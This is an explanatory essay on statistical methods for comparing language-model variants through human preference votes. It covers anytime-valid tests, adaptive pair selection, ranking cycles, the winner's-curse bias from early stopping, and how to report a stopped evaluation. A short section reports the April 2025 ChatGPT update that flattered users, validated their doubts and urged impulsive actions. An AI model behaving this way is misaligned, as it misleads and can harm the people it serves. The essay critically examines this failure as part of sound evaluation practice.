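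Suppose the six variants are ranked so that each beats the one below it 55% of the time. If the advantages add up in log-odds, the top variant beats the third 60% of the time and the bottom one 73% of the time. The next table shows roughly how many judgments each goal takes with e-processes that use the ideal stake for each pair, at a 5% family-wise error rate.

| Goal | Pairs to settle | Threshold | Judgments on those pairs |
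|---|---|---|---|
| Name the best variant | 5 | 100 | 1,360 |
| Test each new variant against the current one, at the bottom of the ladder | 5 | 200 | 1,570 |
| Name the top three | 9 | 180 | 2,110 |
| Rank all six | 15 | 600 | 8,350 |

The thresholds differ because the number of gamblers that could cause an error depends on the goal. To name the best variant, the team waits until one variant's gamblers have reached the threshold against all five others. The team can name the wrong variant only if an inferior variant's gambler reaches the threshold against the true best. There are five such gamblers, so the threshold is 5/0.05, or 100. For the top three, nine gamblers could cause an error, because each of the three weaker variants could appear to beat each of the three stronger ones.

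In a full ranking, the five pairs of neighbouring variants take 6,390 of the 8,350 judgments. Naming the best variant requires separating only one of these pairs, because the best variant has only one neighbour. Comparing the other variants with A also involves only one such pair if A ranks last. If A ranked third, it would have a close rival on each side, and the comparisons would take about 2,780 judgments.

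Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with ten models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After two complete runs of the benchmark, their method had settled 41 of the 45 pairs. But the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs nearly half the time. Every reversal was among three closely matched models.

In simulations by Khosravi and Huo, finding the top two of six models took 22% of a full evaluation, while ranking all six took 51%. With 20 models, finding the top three took 22%, and a full ranking took 90%. The size of the top group hardly mattered, because the amount of evaluation needed depends on the models next to the cut-off. Finding the top two of the 20 took about as much evaluation as finding the top 16.

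The table understates how many judgments it takes to find the best variant or the top three, because the team has to use some judgments to find out which pairs matter. Testing the other variants against A avoids this, since the team knows the five pairs in advance. However, if B and C both beat A, the team still doesn't know which of them to release.

### Choosing which pair to judge next

A team looking for the best variant can use fewer judgments by concentrating on the current leader. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, study this strategy for one person choosing among alternatives. Fifteen alternatives make 105 pairs, too many to ask one person about. Their method, ALEC, updates the ranking after every answer, then pairs the leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't yet been compared with.

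ALEC stops when a Bayesian bound shows that choosing the leader is unlikely to lose much. With a tolerated loss of 5%, this saved 11% to 36% of the comparisons in the remaining budget. Among the simulated runs that stopped this way, at most 9.5% lost more than the tolerance, which is within the 10% limit. The savings may not carry over to preference votes, because each ALEC answer gives how many times better one alternative is than another, which is more information than a vote provides.

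When the goal is to find the top few variants, the most useful pairs to compare are usually those near the cut-off. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a procedure that uses the votes so far to decide how to divide judgments among the pairs. It aims to eliminate the wrong answer that is hardest to rule out as fast as possible, and the paper proves that the procedure is optimal in the limit of many comparisons. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also accounts for the cost of running each model. This is useful if one variant is much slower or more expensive than the others, though in most preference evaluations human judgment probably costs more than running the models.

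### SERPANT

Choosing pairs according to earlier votes can distort ordinary estimates. If B has bad luck in its first 50 comparisons and the team stops testing it, no later votes correct its low win rate. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, designed a method for human votes that allows both adaptive choice and continuous monitoring. They call it SERPANT, short for Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing. For six variants, it works as follows:

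1. Assign a gambler to each of the 30 directions, with a starting capital of 1.
2. Pick a pair, collect a judgment, and update the two gamblers who bet on that pair.
3. Declare that one variant beats another when the gambler betting on it reaches 600.
4. Fill in what follows from earlier results. If B beats C and C beats D, conclude that B beats D without further votes.
5. Stop judging pairs whose order is settled, and choose the next pair from the rest.
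6. End the evaluation when the ranking is detailed enough, or at any other time.

In step 5, past results determine which models are compared next, as in a tournament. Most judgments go to models that are hard to tell apart and important to the result. A version designed to find the top few models stops once it has identified them.

The guarantee still holds when the team chooses pairs adaptively, because the team picks the pair and the stake before it sees the vote. A gambler whose pair isn't chosen keeps the same capital. The chance that any of the 30 gamblers ever reaches 600 on a false claim is therefore at most 30/600, or 5%.

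The bets are fair only if each prompt is an independent draw from the same population. A team with 20 raters also has correlated votes, which a higher threshold doesn't fix. Step 4 assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a variant that beats C also beats everything C beats. If they aren't, the method can produce a false claim about a pair no rater has judged. A team that doubts this assumption can skip step 4 and keep the guarantee for the pairs it tests directly.

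### Ruling out whole orderings

SERPANT corrects for 30 directions as if any combination of them could be true. But if each model has one true score, many combinations are impossible. For example, if B scores higher than C and C higher than D, then D can't score higher than B. Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences use this logic to give each model a range of possible ranks. With 95% probability, all the ranges contain the true ranks at every look.

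The method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings of three models, 4,683 of six and 545,835 of eight. After each test question, the method updates the capital of one gambler for each direction. Then, for each ordering, it averages the capital of the gamblers who must be wrong if that ordering is true. If the average reaches 20, it permanently discards the ordering.

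If an ordering is true, none of the gamblers who contradict it has a favourable bet, so their average capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping the true ordering, and when it does, anything all the remaining orderings agree on is true.

In an example with three models, A, B and C, the gambler betting that A beats C has a capital of 60, and the gamblers betting that A beats B and that B beats C have 30 each. The other three have lost everything. A Bonferroni correction for six directions requires a capital of 120, so it can't settle any pair. But eight of the 13 possible orderings place C level with A or above it, and the method rules out all eight. In the ordering where all three models tie, for example, all six gamblers are wrong, and their average capital is 120/6, which is exactly the 20 needed to rule that ordering out.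 The method can report that A is better than C because it also uses the evidence from comparing A with B and B with C.

The surviving orderings can show that one model is better than another, that a model ranks between second and fourth, or that a model is inside or outside the top three. They can also be used to sort models into tiers. A model in the third tier has at least two models above it, but models in the same tier may still differ.

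In simulations with six models, the exact method settled about 7% more pairs than Bonferroni after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000. The gain is small because only the logarithm of the threshold matters, which is also why the Bonferroni correction requires few extra questions. Checking every ordering is impractical beyond about eight models. For larger groups, Khosravi and Huo provide a fast approximation and a slower exact calculation.

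They tested the method on 395 language models and six benchmarks. Halfway through MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 academic questions, it had identified the better model in 86% of all the pairs that truly differed. Among the top 20 models, which are harder to separate because they perform similarly, it had done so for only 50% of those pairs. On WinoGrande, which has 1,267 questions, the figure for the top 20 was 2%.

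The method also lets a team drop each model as soon as the question about that model is answered. Deciding whether each of the 395 models was in the top three took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, because most models were far from the cut-off. In a simulation with 20 models, dropping them one by one took 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop at the same time. Part of these savings comes from the benchmark's fixed size, because near the end the remaining questions can no longer change the order of some models. That part would not carry over to human votes on an open-ended supply of prompts.

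### Why the method doesn't cover votes between two models

Rank confidence sequences require every model still in the evaluation to have a score on each question. In a side-by-side evaluation, each judgment covers only two models, so the others have no score. Evaluators also can't choose questions based on earlier results, and they must finalize the set of models before the evaluation starts.

The more basic obstacle is that it ranks models by their average scores, which can always be put in order. Head-to-head win rates may not give a consistent ranking, because B can usually beat C, C can usually beat D, and D can usually beat B.

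A team could still use the method by having each rater read all six answers to a prompt and mark each one good or bad. Every variant then gets a score on the same prompts. One rater's six marks are correlated, but the method allows any correlation between models on the same prompt. The drawbacks are that raters must read six answers at a time and that good-or-bad marks give little information about which of two good answers is better.

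Adding variants later is a problem for any method that corrects for a fixed set of comparisons. If the team expects to train G and H next month, it can reserve part of the 5% error budget for them now. If it instead gives each new batch its own 5%, it can't claim a 5% error rate for the whole ranking.

### Choosing within a fixed budget

The methods so far collect judgments until they support a claim with a limited chance of error. A team may instead have a fixed number of judgments and want to make the best choice it can with them. In the ladder of six variants, suppose the team collects 300 judgments, 20 on each pair, and releases the variant with the most wins. It will pick the best variant about three times in four, and most of its wrong picks will be the second-best variant. Identifying the best variant with a 5% error rate takes at least 1,360 judgments.

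Tests with guaranteed error control and tests with a fixed budget differ most when the leading variants are tied. A test with guaranteed error control may never end, because there is no difference to detect. A team with a fixed budget picks one of the tied variants when the budget runs out, and either choice is equally good. But the team can't say how likely it was to be right without making assumptions about the variants, so its result is a poor basis for a public claim.

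Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, designed a method for small budgets that combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single items with comparisons between two items. Ratings quickly show which items are roughly good, but they separate close ones poorly, and raters may mean different things by a thumbs-up. Comparisons separate close items well, but early on the team may waste them on two items that turn out to be the worst. The method can therefore start mainly with ratings and shift to comparisons as the leading items emerge.

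The method gives each item a single hidden quality and keeps a posterior distribution over all the qualities, so comparing two items can also change the estimates for others. If B beats C and D beats E, and then C beats D, the estimate for B rises and the estimate for E falls, although neither took part in the last comparison.

The method scores each possible judgment by how much it would reduce the expected loss from leaving out a good item or including a bad one, divided by the cost of the judgment. This favours items near the cut-off. Near the end, when there are few later judgments to prepare for, Goldberger and Rudi switch to a simpler rule, under which a judgment has value only if it could change the current selection. The simpler rule is less suitable early in an evaluation because a single vote can rarely change the selection then.

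In their simulations, the method did better than the existing alternatives, though they describe those alternatives as limited. They also note that some well-known allocation rules that are nearly optimal with large budgets can do worse than an equal split when budgets are small. A team with a few hundred judgments should simulate its own case before replacing an equal split with a more complicated rule.

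They measure success by the expected shortfall in quality, as Manski does for clinical trials. The alternative, the probability of choosing exactly the right items, treats choosing the second-best variant as no better than choosing the worst, which makes little sense for most releases.

### Bradley–Terry scores

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

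probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Only differences between scores matter, so six variants require five numbers instead of 15 win rates. Each vote also helps estimate the differences between other pairs. If six variants are closely matched and each pair is compared equally often, the model estimates the difference between any two as precisely as three times as many direct judgments of that pair would alone. This makes the model attractive when judgments are expensive.

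The gain depends on the assumption that one score per variant is enough to predict the result of every pairing. Suppose B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs get the same number of votes, the model gives the variants equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true rate is 60%.

If the votes are unevenly spread, the model produces a clear but meaningless ranking. Suppose the pair B and C gets 800 votes and each of the other pairs gets 100. The model ranks B first, D second and C third, and predicts that B beats D 54% of the time, although D wins 60%. If the 800 votes had gone to D and B instead, B would have come last. Collecting ten times as many votes in the same proportions wouldn't help. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) states that different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings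 even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. Its method defines the target scores separately, and its intervals remain valid for that target even if the preference model is wrong.

Even without cycles, the top place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the leading model on most of the platforms studied. The researchers attribute this to the ranking method, which becomes unstable when the leaders are close, but a plain vote count is also unstable in that case. If one model leads another by 5,010 votes to 4,990, removing 21 of the leader's votes reverses the order. A lead of 20 votes in 10,000 is far too small to be statistically significant, so the votes don't establish which model is better.

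### When there is no best variant

Cycles can arise even if each rater and each type of prompt has a consistent ranking. Suppose prompts are split equally among coding, writing and mathematics, and the better of any two variants on each type wins 70% of their comparisons on that type.

| Prompts | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | B | C | D |
| Writing | C | D | B |
| Mathematics | D | B | C |

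B is better than C on coding and mathematics, so it wins 56.7% of their comparisons overall. C beats D by the same margin, and D beats B by the same margin. No variant beats both others, so a rule that waits for such a variant should run indefinitely, and any winner it declares is false.

The team must then decide what "best" means. It could choose the variant with the highest average win rate against all the others. The three variants in this example tie on that measure, and in general the result can change when a variant is added or removed. The team could instead use the highest win rate against the current model, which is easier to explain but doesn't measure how the new variants compare with each other. It could also score each variant on each type of prompt, much as Avelar Menendez and colleagues do for prompt length, and choose according to which users matter most. The team should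 settle on a definition before it sees the votes, because otherwise it can choose the definition that favours the variant it already prefers.

Cycles are hard to detect among close variants. If each of three variants beats the next 60% of the time, detecting the cycle takes about 263 judgments per pair, before any correction for multiple tests. If the win rates are 52%, it takes 6,568 per pair, and most teams will never know whether they have a cycle or a tie. In that case, whichever variant a team picks will still win at least 48% of comparisons against either of the others.

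### Publishing only the best result

A correction for many comparisons works only if it includes all of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents how developers tested many private variants on a public leaderboard and disclosed only the best one. Readers see a single score and can't tell that it was the highest of several.

This inflates the score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants, each with 1,000 votes against other models. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the highest of the ten will be about 2.4 points above the true value on average. With only 200 votes per variant, it will be about 5.4 points too high on average, which is more than B's advantage over A in the running example.

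If the variants really differ, choosing the highest-scoring one is still sensible, and part of its lead is real. The error is publishing the score used to choose it. An anytime-valid test doesn't prevent this because, as Khosravi and Huo point out, its guarantee covers the choice of when to stop or report an evaluation, but not which variants to disclose. The developer can remove the bias by collecting new votes on the chosen variant and publishing only those, whatever they show.

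## What an early stop leaves uncertain

Choosing when to stop a test inflates the winner's score, much as choosing the best of several variants does. A test that ends as soon as B is far enough ahead tends to end when B has been lucky. The stopping boundary keeps the false positive rate at 5%, but it doesn't correct the win rate the team reports.

### Why early winners look too good

Under Pocock's boundary with five looks, B can win at the first look, after 254 judgments, only if its share of them is at least 57.6%. Its true win rate in the running example is 55%, so every test that B wins at the first look overstates its advantage. The next table gives approximate averages for each look.

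| Test ends after | Share of tests | B's average share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 254 judgments | 21% | 59.3% |
| 508 | 26% | 56.6% |
| 761 | 21% | 55.3% |
| 1,015 | 14% | 54.5% |
| 1,269 | 18% | 53.2% |
| All tests | 100% | 56.0% |

Tests that reach the last look understate B's win rate, because most of the runs in which B did well have already ended.

The exaggeration averages only about 1 point across all tests (the unconditional bias), but 4.3 points among tests that stop at the first look (the conditional bias). The unconditional bias is useful for comparing designs, but the conditional bias is more relevant to a reader who knows that a test stopped after 254 judgments.

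A stricter early boundary makes early wins rarer but doesn't make the winner's measured share more accurate. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, B has about a 12% chance of winning at the second look, after 432 judgments. When it does, its average share is again about 59%.

Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, found the same pattern when they simulated a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness. The true improvement in the response rate was 14 percentage points. The estimated improvement averaged 19.7 points in trials that stopped at the single interim look, 11.3 in those that continued, and 14.4 over all trials.

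### The dispute over clinical trials

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a cut of 43%.

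The gap was large mainly in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or strokes. Once the analysis accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the comparison grouped trials by their results, much like moving patients who did well into the treatment group after the fact. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure rather than a subset of its results, and that the whole procedure's bias is negligible. Some critics disclosed financial interests in companies that design or monitor such trials.

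The running example supports their objection. Tests that stop at any of the first four looks give B an average share of 56.6%, compared with 53.2% for tests that reach the last look. B's margin is therefore about twice as large in the stopped tests, although its true win rate is 55% in every test. If a developer pools the votes from many tests of both kinds, B's share is 55%, because longer tests contribute more votes. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* cites a similar result by Schou and Marschner, who found that pooling stopped trials with the rest gives an "essentially unbiased" estimate.

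Bassler's group replied that the stopped trials still looked too favourable when compared with all the trials together, including the stopped ones, with a ratio of 0.85. They also suggested that real trials may not behave like simulated ones, because journals favour positive results and an apparent success can discourage later trials that might have corrected it.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The critics were right that leaving stopped tests out of a pooled average would bias it. But a model developer usually has one stopped test and no others to pool it with, so the conditional bias is the relevant one. A third group of critics, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefit, but wanted researchers to adjust the estimates rather than avoid stopping early.

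Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials whose true effects varied, based on the opinions of eight experienced drug reviewers. The median overestimate of the relative reduction in risk was 14.9 percentage points in typical trials that stopped early, 5.3 points in typical trials that ran to completion and found a significant benefit, and 2.3 points in large trials that stopped early.

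The number of events affected the exaggeration far more than the strictness of the boundary did. Raising the required z-score from 2 to 3 reduced the exaggeration only from 15.7 to 14.5 points. The treatment was truly harmful in fewer than 1% of the apparent successes. An early win is therefore better evidence that B is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

### Adjusting the estimate

Suppose B wins 151 of the first 254 votes, or 59.4%, and the team stops. A conditional correction estimates B's true win rate by finding the rate at which B's share would average 59.4% across the tests that B wins at this look. That rate is about 55%.

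A single vote can change this correction a lot. With 150 votes instead of 151, the estimate is about 53%. With 147, the fewest needed to win, the method gives no sensible estimate, because even a variant with a true win rate of 50% averages nearly 59% when it wins at this look.

Corrections for the unconditional bias are more stable, but they may not help when an evaluation stops at the first look. The median-unbiased estimate, a common choice, is equally likely to be too high or too low over all runs. Robertson and colleagues explain that its standard version leaves a result from the first look unchanged.

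A Bayesian estimate also pulls an extreme early result toward more plausible values. The skeptical Beta(100, 100) prior adds 100 votes for each variant, which turns 59.4% into 55.3%. The estimate is this close to the truth only because the prior happens to suit a variant with a 5-point margin.

### Adjusting the interval

The team can also keep the raw estimate and widen the interval around it. The next table shows three intervals for the same 151 votes and how often each type contains the true 55% when B wins at the first look.

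| Interval | Range for B's win rate | Contains 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | 53.3% to 65.6% | 88% |
| Repeated interval, using Pocock's boundary of 2.41 | 51.9% to 67.0% | 96% |
| Confidence sequence | 49.2% to 69.7% | over 99% |

The confidence sequence includes 50%, so a team that used it as a stopping rule would still be collecting votes.

*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) compared nine types of interval on the cannabis trial. After an early stop, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect 90.7% of the time. The repeated interval contained it 99.5% of the time but was 48% wider.

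They also tested intervals that take the early stop into account directly. The basic version was so wide that it included "no effect" in 82% of the trials that had found an effect. A restricted version leaves out effects so small that stopping this early would have been very unlikely. It contained the true effect 97% of the time and was only 8% wider than the ordinary interval. In the running example, this restriction would keep the lower limit at 51.4% or above.

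The repeated interval is a reasonable default for a preference test because it is easy to calculate and never contradicts the decision to stop. A team that needs a narrower interval can use the restricted version if it has the software and chose the method beforehand.

### Collecting fresh judgments

Votes collected after the decision avoid the bias because they had no influence on when the test stopped. With 385 of these votes, the team can estimate B's win rate to within about 5 percentage points. This brings the total to 639 votes, well below the 1,051 in the fixed-size test. The team should set the number of additional votes in advance, since stopping at a favourable moment would recreate the bias.

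The team could average all 639 votes for more precision, but after a first-look win that average would still be about 1.7 points too high. The fresh votes alone are better for reporting the size of B's advantage. They do not have to confirm the win, because B has already won under the stopping rule.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar separation for programs that try many prompts for a language model and keep those that score best on a benchmark. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it overstates its performance, an error known as the winner's curse. The paper's method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

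Across two academic subjects and two search programs, the winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. This comparison favors SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's weighting, in which a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlisted prompts, which the best prompt should beat even without luck. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks a single winner on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was 0.7 to 0.9 points above that method's estimate.

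Correcting an estimate can also make it noisier, so the right method depends on how the estimate will be used. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared corrections for tests of competing treatments. For deciding which treatment to adopt, they recommend the uncorrected averages. For predicting how well the chosen treatment will perform, they recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are similar. Cross-fitting means choosing a treatment using one part of the data, estimating its performance on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the estimates.

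*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a controlled amount of randomness to the choice of winner, which allows shorter valid intervals while selecting almost as well. These three papers correct only for the choice among candidates, so their corrections don't replace an adjustment for the stopping rule.

### Rare harms

A preference test that stops early also provides less evidence about outcomes other than preference. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped about halfway because the treatment reduced bleeding in the brain. A later review found that vitamin E increased the risk of sepsis, which the shortened trial had not detected.

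Suppose the team checks n of B's answers for a particular harm, such as a dangerous drug dose, and finds none. If the true rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n.

| Answers checked, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 254 | 1.2% |
| 1,269 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If one in 200 of B's answers is harmful, there is a 28% chance that none appears in 254 answers, but only a 0.2% chance that none appears in 1,269. At that rate, a model with a million users could produce thousands of harmful answers a day.

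The limit depends on how many answers were checked for the harm. Answers from tied comparisons count too, so with 30% ties, 254 decisive votes correspond to about 363 answers from B and a limit of 0.8%. But a rater who picks the clearer of two answers may never notice a wrong dose.

The team can keep checking B for harm after it stops buying judgments, because those checks don't require a second variant or a preference vote. It can generate thousands more answers from B, use an automated filter to find suspicious ones, and have experts review them. It must also estimate how many harmful answers the filter misses. Deliberately risky prompts will reveal problems faster, but they don't show how often those problems occur in normal use.

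### Languages, subgroups and harmlessness

Early results are even less certain for subgroups of users. If the team divides 254 judgments equally among ten languages, the ordinary 95% interval for each language extends about 19 points on either side of the estimate. After 1,269 judgments, it still extends about 9 points. B could therefore win overall and still lose badly in one language.

ICH warns that trials stopped early provide less information about safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups, and that the need for this information usually limits how early an interim look should occur. A model developer can likewise set a minimum sample. To bring the upper limit on the rate of a harm below 0.5%, the team needs 600 answers with none harmful. In the Pocock design, it could skip the looks at 254 and 508 judgments and begin at 761. With the same boundary, the average test length at a 55% win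 rate rises from 715 judgments to about 900.

If the team needs a separate interval for each language, it may also have to distribute the judgments differently. Hait shows that an overall interval built from separate ones is narrowest when each group's number of judgments is roughly proportional to its share of use raised to the power 2/3, assuming equal costs and similar variation in each group. With two languages, one with 20% of use and the other with 80%, the smaller one would get about 28% of the judgments. This rule doesn't ensure a useful result for a very small language.

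The team needs a separate question and margin for harmlessness. It might ask separate raters which answer is less likely to cause harm, and require B to be non-inferior to A within 2 points. If the variants are equally harmless, showing non-inferiority with 90% power takes about 6,568 judgments, far more than the preference test. Neither test needs a stricter threshold when B must pass both, for the same reason as with several mixes of users. But the team must wait for both results before it releases B.

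A lucky run of preference votes that ends a test early can also distort the other measures. The US Food and Drug Administration says in guidance quoted by Robertson and colleagues that the bias applies to any outcome correlated with the main one. If raters who prefer B also tend to call it more helpful, its helpfulness score will be too high when a lucky run for B stops the test.

### When people prefer the worse answer

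No stopping rule can test whether preference is the right thing to measure. If people choose B because it flatters them, more votes will only make the team more certain that people prefer B.

Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, small-scale tests suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the new behaviour included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

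A larger preference test might not have prevented this. The users' positive response may have accurately reflected what they liked in the short term. The missing evidence was about a different quality, and the expert testers' doubts were an early sign of it.

A developer can add measures that don't depend on whether the user is pleased. Experts can check the facts in a random sample of answers, and testers can state mistaken opinions to see whether the model agrees. The developer should decide beforehand how bad a result on these measures would block a release, because a clear win on preference will make a bad result tempting to dismiss. Some effects appear only after repeated use, so a test of single answers can miss them at any sample size.

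### Reporting a stopped evaluation

Clinical researchers often leave out details that readers need to judge an early stop. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 such trials and found that many did not adequately report how the decision to stop was made. According to Liu and Garrison, 28 of these trials used no stricter threshold at the interim look, and another 28 did not describe their monitoring or state a threshold. Robertson and colleagues cite a review that found an adjusted interval in only 2% of 425 articles on two-stage trials.

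A report on a preference test can give the essentials in a short table. This one describes the example with 151 votes for B, assuming another 60 decisive judgments arrived after the stop.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned looks | Five, one after every 254 decisive judgments |
| Stopping rule | Pocock's boundary, z = 2.41 for either variant, 5% two-sided error rate, no futility rule |
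| Planned maximum | 1,269 decisive judgments |
| Actual stop | First look, because B crossed the boundary with 151 of 254 votes |
| Ties | 109, not counted in the win rate |
| Raw win rate | 59.4%, probably too high because of the early stop |
| Adjusted interval | 51.9% to 67.0%, repeated confidence interval |
| Late judgments | 31 of 60 for B, which makes 58.0% overall |
| Other outcomes | No dangerous doses in 363 answers checked, so the rate is probably below 0.8% |

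The report should also give the number of raters and prompts, explain any departure from the plan, and list the other variants the team tested.

Robertson and colleagues advise researchers to choose one main adjusted estimate before the trial and report the raw estimate beside it. Without that advance choice, a team could calculate several adjusted estimates and publish the most flattering. If no suitable adjustment exists, the team can simulate its stopping rule at several plausible win rates and report how large the exaggeration would be at each.

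Researchers should report the looks and stopping rule even when a test runs to its planned maximum. In the running example, B's share averages only 53.2% in tests that reach the maximum, so a reader who doesn't know about the earlier looks would probably underestimate B's advantage.
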